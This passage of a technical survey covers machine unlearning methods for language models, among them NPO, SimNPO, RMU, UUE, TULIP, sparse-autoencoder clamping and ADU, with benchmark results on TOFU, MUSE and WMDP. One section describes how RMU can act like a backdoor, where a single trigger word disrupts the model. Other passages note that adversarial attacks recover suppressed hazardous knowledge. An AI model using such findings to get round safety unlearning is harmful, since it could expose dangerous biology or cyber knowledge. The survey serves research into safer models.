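Gradient ascent pushes an answer's probability down at full strength, no matter how unlikely the answer already is. Zhang and colleagues' bounded loss, negative preference optimization (NPO), pushes less as the answer becomes less likely. They derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human preferences without reinforcement learning.

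### The implicit reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to simplify RLHF. Its last stage trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here *R*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and β sets the cost of moving away from the reference. The problem has an exact solution:

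$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and *Z*(*x*) rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β = 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of about 2.7.

Computing *Z*(*x*) would mean summing over every possible answer, so Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

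$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{ref}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The other term, the scaled log-ratio between the model and its reference, is called the implicit reward. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, if training has doubled an answer's probability, and about −0.07 if training has halved it.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, gives the probability that a person prefers answer *y_w* to answer *y_l* as σ(*R_w* − *R_l*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*)). Subtracting one reward from the other cancels *Z*(*x*), so the loss needs only the two models' probabilities:

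$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{ref}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. Each pair of answers has a weight that shrinks as the implicit rewards come to rank the two correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

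### Dropping the preferred answer

A forget set usually contains only the bad half of each pair. Zhang and colleagues treat every forget-set answer as *y_l* and delete the term for *y_w*. Write *r* for the model's probability of the forbidden answer divided by the reference model's. The NPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)\big]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big]$$

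Deleting the term has the same effect as pairing each forbidden answer with an imaginary preferred one whose probability never changes. The loss therefore no longer compares two real answers, and Wang and colleagues call the step heuristic. It does have a lower bound, since it approaches zero as *r* does. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{NPO}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

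The second factor is the gradient used in gradient ascent, so the two methods differ only in the weight in front of it. The table shows this weight for β = 0.1. Because *r* compares the probabilities of whole answers, which are products over many tokens, modest changes to each token's probability can make it very small. The second column gives the average change per token for an answer of 50 tokens.

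| Ratio *r* | Token probability compared with the reference | NPO weight | Gradient ascent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| *e*^(−10) | 82% | 0.54 | 1 |
| *e*^(−50) | 37% | 0.013 | 1 |

Once the average token has lost about two-thirds of its original probability, NPO barely lowers it further. β determines when this happens. At *r* = *e*^(−10), the weight is 0.95 with β = 0.01 but only 0.00009 with β = 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

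### How much slower the model drifts

Zhang and colleagues also analyse logistic regression with forget examples that hardly overlap. They prove that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO, which they describe as exponentially slower.

The reason is that the push fades exponentially with the distance already covered. If the model has moved a distance *d* and the next push is proportional to *e*^(−β*d*), then after *t* steps

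$$d(t)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+\beta C t)$$

where *C* is a constant that depends on the data and the step size. Suppose *C* is 1, β is 0.1 and gradient ascent moves one unit per step. After 1,000 steps gradient ascent has moved 1,000 units and NPO about 46. After 10,000 steps the distances are 10,000 and about 69.

NPO therefore slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Although the loss is bounded, the model can always lower it a little further by making the answer even less likely. The proof doesn't cover language models, where the forget examples share most of their vocabulary and grammar with other text, so the evidence that NPO prevents collapse in practice comes from experiments.

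### NPO on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, using TOFU's invented authors and training for ten epochs. They counted a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When the model had to forget 1 per cent of the authors, NPO and some older methods passed this threshold, but gradient ascent peaked at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. At 5 per cent, only versions of NPO passed. At 10 per cent, only NPO combined with cross-entropy on the retain set passed while keeping most of the model's utility.

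They then extended the benchmark to larger forget sets. The version with the retain term was the only one to pass at 20 and 30 per cent. At 50 per cent, its forget quality fell to about 0.001 with the standard settings. After they raised the weight of the retain term to 5, forget quality passed 0.05 and utility stayed above 0.55. With a weight of 12, it exceeded both values when forgetting 90 per cent of the authors.

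Two choices make these results look somewhat better than a developer could expect. The main comparison scores each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, which a developer couldn't identify without a retrained model. For the larger forget sets, Zhang and colleagues measured forget quality only on the original 10 per cent of authors, because TOFU supplies the necessary paraphrases and wrong answers only for them. The choice of epoch probably mattered less for NPO than for the other methods, though, because NPO was more stable than gradient ascent and its forget quality levelled off after several epochs.

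Unexpectedly, raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 in the 10 per cent task improved forgetting as well as utility, although a weight of 5 made forgetting worse again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The resulting model wrote fluent sentences in the style of the original answers but with the wrong details, much as a retrained model does. The form of those sentences came from the retain set, since the NPO loss does not favour fluent text.

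### The objection to the reference model

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that NPO distributes its unlearning effort badly because it compares the current model with the original one. Suppose two forbidden answers now have the same probability, *e*^(−60). The original model had memorised one well and gave it a probability of *e*^(−10), while the other started at *e*^(−50). With β = 0.1, NPO gives the well-memorised answer a weight of 0.013 and the other 0.54, so it pushes about 40 times harder on the answer the model barely knew. A model retrained without the forbidden answers would have seen neither, so there is no obvious reason to treat them differently.

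In their tests on 5 per cent of TOFU, forget quality after NPO was close to zero for strongly memorised answers. It was 0.58 for the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 for the longer half. They also point out that *r* starts at 1 for every example, so NPO behaves like gradient ascent in the early steps, when it does much of its damage to utility.

Their alternative, SimNPO, removes the reference model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length |*y*|:

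$$\mathcal{L}_{SimNPO}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

The margin γ demands stronger suppression when it is above zero, at a cost in utility, and they normally set it to zero. If *p̄* is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, the weight on the gradient becomes

$$\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}$$

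With β = 1, the first factor is 0.95 when *p̄* is 0.9 and 0.18 when *p̄* is 0.1, regardless of the probabilities the original model assigned. The second factor stops long answers from dominating the update just because they contain more tokens.

On the 5 per cent task, SimNPO raised forget quality from NPO's 0.79 to 0.99 and utility from 0.57 to 0.58; the retrained model's utility was 0.62. The improvement in forget quality is smaller than it looks, because with 200 questions, under TOFU's formula, these scores correspond to largest gaps from the retrained model of roughly 0.07 for NPO and 0.06 for SimNPO. The difference was clearer on MUSE's Harry Potter books, where SimNPO scored 48.3 on retained questions and NPO scored 23.7.

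Removing the reference model also causes problems. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) objects that SimNPO has no term to limit how far the model moves from its original state, and reports a severe loss of utility even with a retain term. The reference model had given a rough measure of when to stop. SimNPO instead uses the answer's current probability, which works only if a low probability means that the model has forgotten the answer. But some long or unusual answers have a low probability even before unlearning begins.

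### No replacement for the forbidden answer

Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes NPO as learning only from undesirable answers, without a preferred alternative. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) showed the effect of this for gradient ascent on a single token. The update lowers the forbidden token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability.

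In the earlier example of Harry Potter's best friends, "Hermione" has probability 0.39 and all tokens other than the two names share 0.01, so the push that raises "Hermione" is 39 times as strong as the push on those other tokens combined. NPO multiplies both pushes by the same weight, so the probability still moves mostly to "Hermione", only more slowly. The implicit reward for "Ron" falls as intended, but the model answers "Hermione" instead.

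Cha and colleagues chose the replacement deliberately. Their inverted hinge loss for a token *x_t* is

$$\mathcal{L}_{IHL}=1+p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\max_{v\neq x_t}p_\theta(v\mid x_{<t})$$

The loss lowers the probability of the forbidden token and raises that of the runner-up. It always lies between 0 and 2, and it gives the model a specific word to write, which should help to keep the text fluent. In the Harry Potter example, however, the runner-up is again "Hermione", which is part of the same knowledge. The runner-up is a sensible choice only when it is unrelated to the knowledge being removed.

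### Supplying a preferred answer

A developer can also supply the preferred answer missing from the DPO pair, using either a refusal or an alternative fact. In TOFU, the preferred answer to a question about Carmen Montenegro's genre could be "I don't know" or "romance". The alternative fact has the form of a normal answer but is false.

Zhang and colleagues tried DPO with refusals and found that the model began to answer "I don't know" to questions of common knowledge. It also failed to reach a forget quality of 0.05 when forgetting 5 per cent of the authors. The low forget quality is weak evidence that the model retained the facts, because TOFU compares the model with a retrained one, which guesses instead of refusing.

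DPO did better in Fan and colleagues' comparison of 12 methods on WMDP. When they averaged results for multiple-choice and written answers, DPO was the best of the refusal-based methods. It did much better than IDK+AP, which trains the model to refuse forget questions and to give its normal answers to retained ones. Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to IDK+AP's stricter loss, which keeps pushing up the probability of the refusal. The weight DPO gives an example shrinks once the refusal is far enough ahead of the original answer.

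DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. If the refusal drops to half its original probability and the forbidden answer to a thousandth, the loss still falls, and the model may then write a third answer that its developers didn't choose.

Training on the new answer alone, without penalising the old one, is less reliable still. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to give new answers to questions about 5 per cent of the authors in TOFU, the extraction strength of the old answers rose from 0.77 to 0.84. A positive example trains the model to give a new answer to one question, but the model can still produce the original answer if something else in the prompt elicits it.

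### Penalising only the words that matter

NPO computes a single weight for a whole forbidden answer and penalises every word in it. In "Carmen Montenegro was born in Santiago", that includes common words such as "was" and "in", although only "Santiago" reveals the fact. Wang and colleagues developed token-wise NPO, which computes a separate weight for each token. They compared it with their confidence-weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's loss by a power of the token's probability. The table shows their results for the 5 per cent task, all with a KL retain term. Forget quality is on a logarithmic scale, where zero is the best possible score.

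| Method | Extraction strength, retained | Extraction strength, forgotten | Utility | Forget quality (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 | −32.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −12.4 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.53 | −10.0 |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.63 | −32.1 |
| Confidence-weighted ascent | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.64 | −16.3 |

Both token-level methods forgot more than NPO and preserved far more of the answers they were meant to keep. However, token-wise NPO scored no better than the untouched model on forget quality, and the ruined gradient ascent model beat both. Wang and colleagues give more weight to extraction strength because they want the knowledge removed as fully as possible. The results in the last column would be a serious problem for a deletion request.

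Their analysis also helps explain NPO's weakness. NPO tends to give more weight to examples whose removal does little harm to other knowledge. This protects the model, but these examples often contribute little to forgetting.

Other researchers identify the unwanted words before training. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) either asked ChatGPT to mark these words or hid each word in turn and had a small language model predict it. They treated a word as general if the small model predicted it correctly.

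Zhou and colleagues found that restricting NPO to the unwanted words did not do enough to preserve the model's utility. In their test on 5 per cent of TOFU, ordinary NPO, apparently without a retain term, lowered utility from 0.76 to 0.11, and the restricted version still lost 74 per cent of the original utility. The model got worse at the general words even though the loss no longer penalised them, so the researchers added ordinary cross-entropy on those words.

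They also replaced the NPO term, because a token's probability can fall in two ways. Suppose a forbidden token and one other token both have a logit of 5, so that each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the forbidden token's logit to 3 reduces its probability to 0.12, but so does raising the other token's logit to 7. The second route makes an unrelated token more likely, perhaps in other contexts too. Their loss compares logits directly, averaging over the unwanted words *ŷ*:

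$$\mathcal{L}_{LPL}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|\hat y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\hat y|}\big(z_i^{ref}-z_i^{\theta}\big)\right)\right]$$

The model can reduce this loss only by lowering the logits of the unwanted words. When forgetting 10 per cent of the authors, the full method kept 70 per cent of the original utility and had the best forget quality of the methods tested.

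This design specifies much more of the answer than NPO does. The cross-entropy term trains the model to keep writing "Carmen Montenegro was born in", and the logit term rules out "Santiago". Neither term specifies a replacement, but the sentence requires a place name, so the model will probably invent one.

It also depends on finding the right words, and recent papers disagree about how to do that:

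- *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) trains two assistant models on different data and selects the tokens on which their predictions differ.
- Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, give more weight to tokens where the model's prediction has high entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability over many options. They report that this works better than earlier token-level methods. It might still miss facts that a model knows by heart, since the model should be nearly certain of those.
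- *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) combines entropy with a measure of how strongly each token depends on the knowledge in question.
- *Learning What to Forget* (2026) looks for conflict with the retain set, on the reasoning that penalising a structural word harms retained text and penalising a specific name doesn't.

### Where these losses stand

NPO remains a standard baseline. For example, *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) applies it, with and without a retain term, to claims extracted from research papers. But NPO is no longer the strongest method in most comparisons, and SimNPO ranked well above it in tests by Dorna and colleagues.

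In Fan and colleagues' comparison of 12 methods on WMDP, SimNPO was also the best of the losses that push a model away from its old answers. As a group, these losses caused the most forgetting, measured by both multiple-choice and written answers. But they ranked last when utility was also counted, because they damaged the model's ability to write more than refusal-based methods and methods that disrupt internal activations did.

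The rankings also change with the settings. Two teams applied these losses to Llama 2 7B on MUSE's news articles, each time with a retain term. The scores in the table measure how well the model reproduces the forgotten articles, answers questions about them, and answers questions about retained articles.

| Method and team | Forgotten text | Forgotten questions | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
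| Retrained, SimNPO team | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| NPO, SimNPO team | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO, SimNPO team | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 |
| NPO, Zhou and colleagues | 0.0 | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| SimNPO, Zhou and colleagues | 35.3 | 53.0 | 45.8 |
| Targeted words, Zhou and colleagues | 29.4 | 54.7 | 43.7 |

SimNPO almost completely suppressed the articles' text in one team's runs, but in the other team's runs the model could still reproduce much of it. NPO removed fewer of the facts than SimNPO in the first team's runs and more in the second team's. In every run, the unlearned model still answered more questions about the articles than the retrained model did, even when it could no longer reproduce their text.

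## Changing internal activations or selected weights

Gradient ascent, NPO and similar methods compute their loss from the probabilities a model gives to words. Other methods change the model's internal activations, the values it computes on the way to those probabilities, or try to find the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge and change only those.

A language model is a stack of layers, typically 32 in a 7-billion-parameter model. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and each layer adjusts the list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The list that leaves a layer is the token's hidden activation at that layer, and the model turns the last layer's activations into logits. After training, the same weights produce different activations for different texts.

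*The WMDP Benchmark* introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) together with the benchmark's test questions. RMU is based on the idea that if the activations for a passage about engineering viruses carry no usable information halfway through the model's layers, the later layers should be unable to give a useful answer, however the user words the question.

### Pushing activations towards a random vector

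An early version of the paper used a method called CUT, which tried to give the model a novice's activations. The team ran the original model on prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and pushed the activations on hazardous text in the resulting direction. They warned that a badly chosen direction might damage the model in unintended ways. RMU, which replaced CUT, uses a random direction instead. It works as follows:

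1. The developer chooses one layer, usually by trying several.
2. The software draws a random vector *u* of length 1 and multiplies it by a constant *c*.
3. Training moves the layer's activations on hazardous text towards *c·u*.
4. On ordinary text, training holds the activations close to those of the reference model.

The loss has one term for each of the last two steps:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f\in D_f}\big\|h_\theta(x_f)-c\,u\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r\in D_r}\big\|h_\theta(x_r)-h_{ref}(x_r)\big\|^2$$

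*h* is a token's activation at the chosen layer, and α weights the retain term. Each term averages the squared distances over the tokens in a text. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, so the target is (6, 8). An activation of (3, 1) on hazardous text adds 3² + 7² = 58 to the loss. If the activation on ordinary text has drifted from (2, 5) to (2.1, 4.9), the squared distance is 0.02. With α = 1,200, a value used in later experiments, this drift adds 24.

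Unlike the gradient ascent objective, RMU's forget term has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when the model's activations match the target. The designer chooses this target, but it doesn't correspond to any sentence. The later layers were never trained to process such a vector, which probably explains why RMU models so often write nonsense about hazardous topics.

Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves enough memory to apply the method to a 34-billion-parameter model. The forget set contained research papers for biology and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. The retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The team had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but forgetting worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. Training on similar text could restore the hazardous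 knowledge. They left out chemistry because they doubted that the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

The table shows the early results with CUT, in per cent. Random guessing scores 25 in every column.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi 34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
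| Yi 34B, after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

This was a large advance at the time, since SCRUB, the best of the older methods on biology, lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 45.2 and reduced MMLU to 53.7. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran RMU on Zephyr in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, and the model scored 28.8 on biology, 28.0 on cybersecurity and 56.9 on MMLU. The random direction worked about as well as the novice direction.

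The WMDP team also tested whether unlearned models still held hidden knowledge. Linear probes trained on the activations of CUT models did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts got the original Yi model to answer two hazardous questions in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, the search covered only two questions, and later attacks recovered knowledge that RMU had suppressed.

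### Changing only some features

RMU moves every number in the activation, including those that matter for harmless text. Chen and colleagues tried to concentrate the change on the numbers that distinguish the two kinds of text. Their method, SRMU, averages each number in the activation over the forget set (*v_f*) and the retain set (*v_r*) and computes its importance:

$$I=\log\left(1+\frac{v_f}{v_r+\epsilon}\right)$$

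The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A number that averages 4 on hazardous text and 1 on ordinary text gets an importance of log 5, or 1.61. If the averages are reversed, the importance is 0.22. The software divides both by the largest importance, here 1.61, to get 1 and 0.14, then multiplies them by a constant and a random sign. The result replaces *c·u* as the target.

This formula also pulls the unimportant numbers towards zero, because their target values are close to zero. The pull seems to have little effect, since the model hardly changed when the researchers set the whole target to zero.

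The next table gives their results on Zephyr with two retain sets. One is WikiText, and the other comes from the same field as the forget set and shares a fifth to a quarter of its vocabulary. Adaptive RMU, from *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, adjusts *c* to the size of the original activations.

| Method | WMDP average, WikiText | MMLU, WikiText | WMDP average, same field | MMLU, same field |
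|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.7 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 28.4 | 56.9 | 44.8 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.0 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | 27.2 | 57.1 | 37.7 | 52.5 |

SRMU is barely better than RMU when the retain set is WikiText, but clearly better when it is overlapping text. With overlapping text, nearly all of SRMU's advantage over Adaptive RMU comes from biology. The unlearned model still keeps more than two-fifths of the original model's score above chance, so SRMU only partly solves the problem of overlap. Both the importance weights and the random signs help to preserve general ability. With WikiText as the retain set, MMLU fell to 51.7 without the weights, and below 30 when every number had the same sign.

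### Editing where retained text leaves room

Another way to protect the model's behaviour on ordinary text is to restrict which changes unlearning can make. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) insert a small matrix *U*, called an adapter, into several middle layers. The adapter multiplies the activation *h* and starts as the identity matrix, so at first it changes nothing. Unlearning adds an edit *E* to *U*, and the aim is to keep *Eh* close to zero for every activation from the retain set.

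To do this, they look for directions that retained activations hardly use. If *H_R* is the matrix of these activations, the directions are the eigenvectors of *H_R H_Rᵀ* with eigenvalues below a threshold γ. A projection matrix *N* keeps only the part of an activation that lies along them, and the method, UUE, solves

$$\min_{E=EN}\;\big\|(U+E)H_F+A_F\big\|^2+\lambda\|E\|^2$$

where *H_F* holds the forget set's activations. *A_F* holds altered versions of them, which the researchers construct to make the original answers *more* likely. The plus sign in front of *A_F* means that the edit aims for the opposite of these. The solution is a formula, so the last step needs no gradual training.

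Suppose again that activations have two numbers, and that retained text uses only the first. The edit may then respond only to the second. It can affect a forget example with activation (2, 3) because of the 3, but it can't affect forget examples that also use only the first number. The directions that a set of activations doesn't use form its null space. Null-space projection therefore protects retained knowledge, but it can't remove knowledge whose activations use only directions that retained text also uses.

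On Zephyr, UUE lowered the WMDP average from 54.5 to 35.4 and MMLU from 60.8 to 48.7. In the same tests, RMU lowered them to 35.6 and 42.4. UUE's cybersecurity score was worse than RMU's, at 33.8 against 30.4. On Yi 34B, UUE did better than RMU on all three measures, but the model still answered 45.2 per cent of the biology questions correctly. In TOFU's easiest task, forgetting 1 per cent of the authors, UUE reached a forget quality of 0.054 with Phi-1.5, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. At 5 per cent, every method in the study scored below 0.000001.

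UUE does not specify a new answer either, and the researchers say several of its replies are incoherent. One model, when asked where an invented author was born, replied "I can't reliably the birthplace." Anyone who has the weights can remove the adapter, as with ULD's assistant.

### Choosing the layer for each input

In the UUE experiments, edits to early layers damaged retained knowledge and edits to late layers caused little forgetting. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, argue that no single layer suits every input. They used a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on all of TOFU's authors and a retrained model that had never seen 5 per cent of them. The retrained model correctly predicted 61 per cent of the tokens in answers about the excluded authors, since many of those tokens are ordinary grammar. When the researchers replaced one of its intermediate-layer activations with the corresponding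 activation from the first model, it predicted practically every token correctly.

The replaced activation must already have contained the answer, which the later layers only had to convert into text. The layer at which the answer was complete varied widely between tokens.

TULIP estimates this layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation to see which token it would produce. TULIP picks the earliest layer from which the forbidden token remains the top prediction, and trains the activation there to be at right angles to that token's output vector. A retain term keeps activations on other text unchanged at every layer.

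On the 5 per cent task, TULIP's forget quality was 0.89, compared with 0.14 for RMU, and both had a utility of 0.94. Using TULIP's choice of layer with RMU's loss raised RMU's forget quality from 0.09 to 0.39 in a single run. Storing the weights at 4-bit precision lowered TULIP's forget quality to 0.30 and largely removed its advantage.

TULIP's answers are also more natural. When asked for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi, the RMU model gave the name it was supposed to forget, Hina Ameen. The TULIP model gave "Anaya Jehangir", the same wrong answer as the retrained model. That name came from the later layers, which TULIP is designed to leave intact, and nobody had chosen it as a replacement.

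The WMDP results of these studies are hard to compare because they report different scores for RMU itself, even though each used Zephyr, whose original biology score was between 64 and 65.

| Study | Biology, RMU | Biology, new method | MMLU, RMU | MMLU, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRMU | 28.8 | 28.5 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| UUE | 40.9 | 37.0 | 42.4 | 48.7 |
| TULIP | 45.2 | 37.0 | 51.2 | 52.8 |

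The three RMU scores on biology differ by more than 16 points, twice the largest improvement any new method shows. The MMLU scores may not be strictly comparable, because the UUE study focused on subjects close to the hazardous ones, but UUE and TULIP both removed less biology knowledge than RMU did when Chen and colleagues tuned it. Their gains over RMU may partly reflect weak RMU settings.

### Harmless questions that contain the wrong word

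Thaker and colleagues found that an RMU model failed ordinary exam questions when a wrong option mentioned SARS-CoV-2. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2026) later showed that a single word from the forget set can be enough to disrupt an unlearned model, even when the question is harmless and the user isn't trying to attack the model.

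They compare this to a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with a model's training so that a trigger word sets off unwanted behaviour. RMU trains the model to respond to hazardous text with a particular activation. The model can learn to associate that activation with individual words in the text, and any of those words can then trigger it in other contexts. On this account, RMU hides the knowledge behind a trigger instead of erasing it.

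Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, adds random noise to the retain side of training as a defence against the backdoor. Presumably, a model that has learned to answer normally despite small disturbances is less easily disrupted by a stray word. Huu-Tien and colleagues report that the noise made unlearned models significantly more robust without weakening forgetting or retained performance, and that it can be added to different models and unlearning methods. However, it only addresses the side effect and doesn't remove the knowledge that the trigger hides.

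### Switching off features

Individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning, because a model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activation as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are close to zero. Many features respond to a recognisable concept. Developers can change a feature while the model runs, then convert the list back into an ordinary activation.

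Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried clamping sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They selected features that were often active on hazardous biology texts and almost never on harmless ones. Their "Clamp Prime" method sets a selected feature to −300 whenever it becomes active. "Refusal Clamp" sets a different feature, associated with refusals, to −500 whenever any of ten selected features becomes active.

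| Model | WMDP biology | Four MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 |

Khoriaty and colleagues combined the two columns into one score, on which Refusal Clamp beat RMU by 0.82 to 0.81. The table shows more side effects for Refusal Clamp than for RMU, although they describe their approach as having fewer. Refusal Clamp cut the model's above-chance score on the harmless subjects by more than a tenth, while RMU did not reduce it at all. Those subjects were history, geography, human ageing and computer science, so the test would have missed most of the damage to ordinary biology.

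It's also unclear why Refusal Clamp works. A strongly negative value should make a refusal feature less active, not more, and the model produced gibberish under an adversarial attack. The clamp may simply disrupt the model, much as RMU does, though developers can see which features trigger it. The method requires a trained autoencoder with labelled features, which is slow and expensive to make. Developers also have to keep the weights private, because the clamp is as easy to remove as UUE's adapter.

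### Blocking the paths to the knowledge

Some methods first try to locate the parts of the model that produce the unwanted answer. In *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined attention, the mechanism by which a layer draws on earlier tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, each of which assigns a weight to every earlier token. Some heads give most of the weight to nearby tokens, while others draw on tokens much further back.

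ADU searches a forget example for places where the short-range attention heads suddenly attend further back, which often happens just before an important word. It then finds the earlier sensitive tokens that the long-range heads repeatedly attend to. Training lowers the attention weight on the paths between these places and the sensitive tokens. Other loss terms preserve ordinary language modelling and short-range attention.

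On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ADU lowered the biology score from 71.9 to 27.3 and the cybersecurity score from 45.4 to 28.0. The MMLU score fell from 68.2 to 62.8 with ADU and to 53.4 with RMU. ADU also lowered the score on school mathematics problems by nine points.

The researchers then tested whether they had found the right paths by swapping what passed along them between the original and unlearned models.

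| Model | WMDP average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6 | 68.2 |
| Original, with the selected paths from ADU | 36.4 | 67.6 |
| Original, with random paths from ADU | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| ADU | 27.7 | 62.8 |
| ADU, with the selected paths restored | 47.2 | 63.4 |
| ADU, with random paths restored | 28.8 | 61.6 |

The selected paths matter far more than the same number of random ones, but they explain only part of the drop, since training without the path loss already lowered the WMDP average to 47.8. Restoring the paths (fifth row) brings back more than three-fifths of what the model had lost, so the knowledge must still be in the model. ADU therefore suppresses the knowledge by blocking access to it.

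### LACUNA: testing whether the right weights changed

Swapping paths can show that a part of the model matters for an answer, but not that a fact is stored there. Nobody knows which weights store a fact in an ordinary model, and checking one localisation method against another would only measure whether they agree. Earlier studies had also found that the success of an edit did not depend on changing the weights such methods picked. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore chose where the facts would be stored before the model learned them.

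They continued pre-training two open models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and randomly assigned each group its own 5 per cent of the weights, leaving out a few parts of the model such as the last two layers. When the model trained on someone's details, they set the gradient to zero for all weights outside that group's share. Ordinary text could change every weight. With shares of 1 or 2 per cent, the models failed to memorise enough.

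The team then kept only details that the models could recall. For each of four types (email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licence numbers), they put 100 people from three of the groups in the forget set and 100 from the other three in the retain set. In each test, the model had to forget one type of detail and keep another, because some methods couldn't separate two sets of the same type.

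Precision is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups' share shows more sign of unlearning than a random one from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team tried several ways of measuring the change, including its size and whether it reversed what the weight had learned, and reported each method's best result.

They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method, changes matrices in the early and middle layers and uses null-space projection to protect other facts. MemFlex finds parts of the model where the gradients from the forget and retain sets point in different directions. SimNPO does not try to localise the knowledge. For comparison, they also ran an "oracle" method, which applied gradient ascent with a retain term only to weights already identified as the correct ones. The table shows the percentage of email address tokens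 that the 1B model still reproduced correctly.

| Method | Precision | Forgotten details | Retained details | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 |

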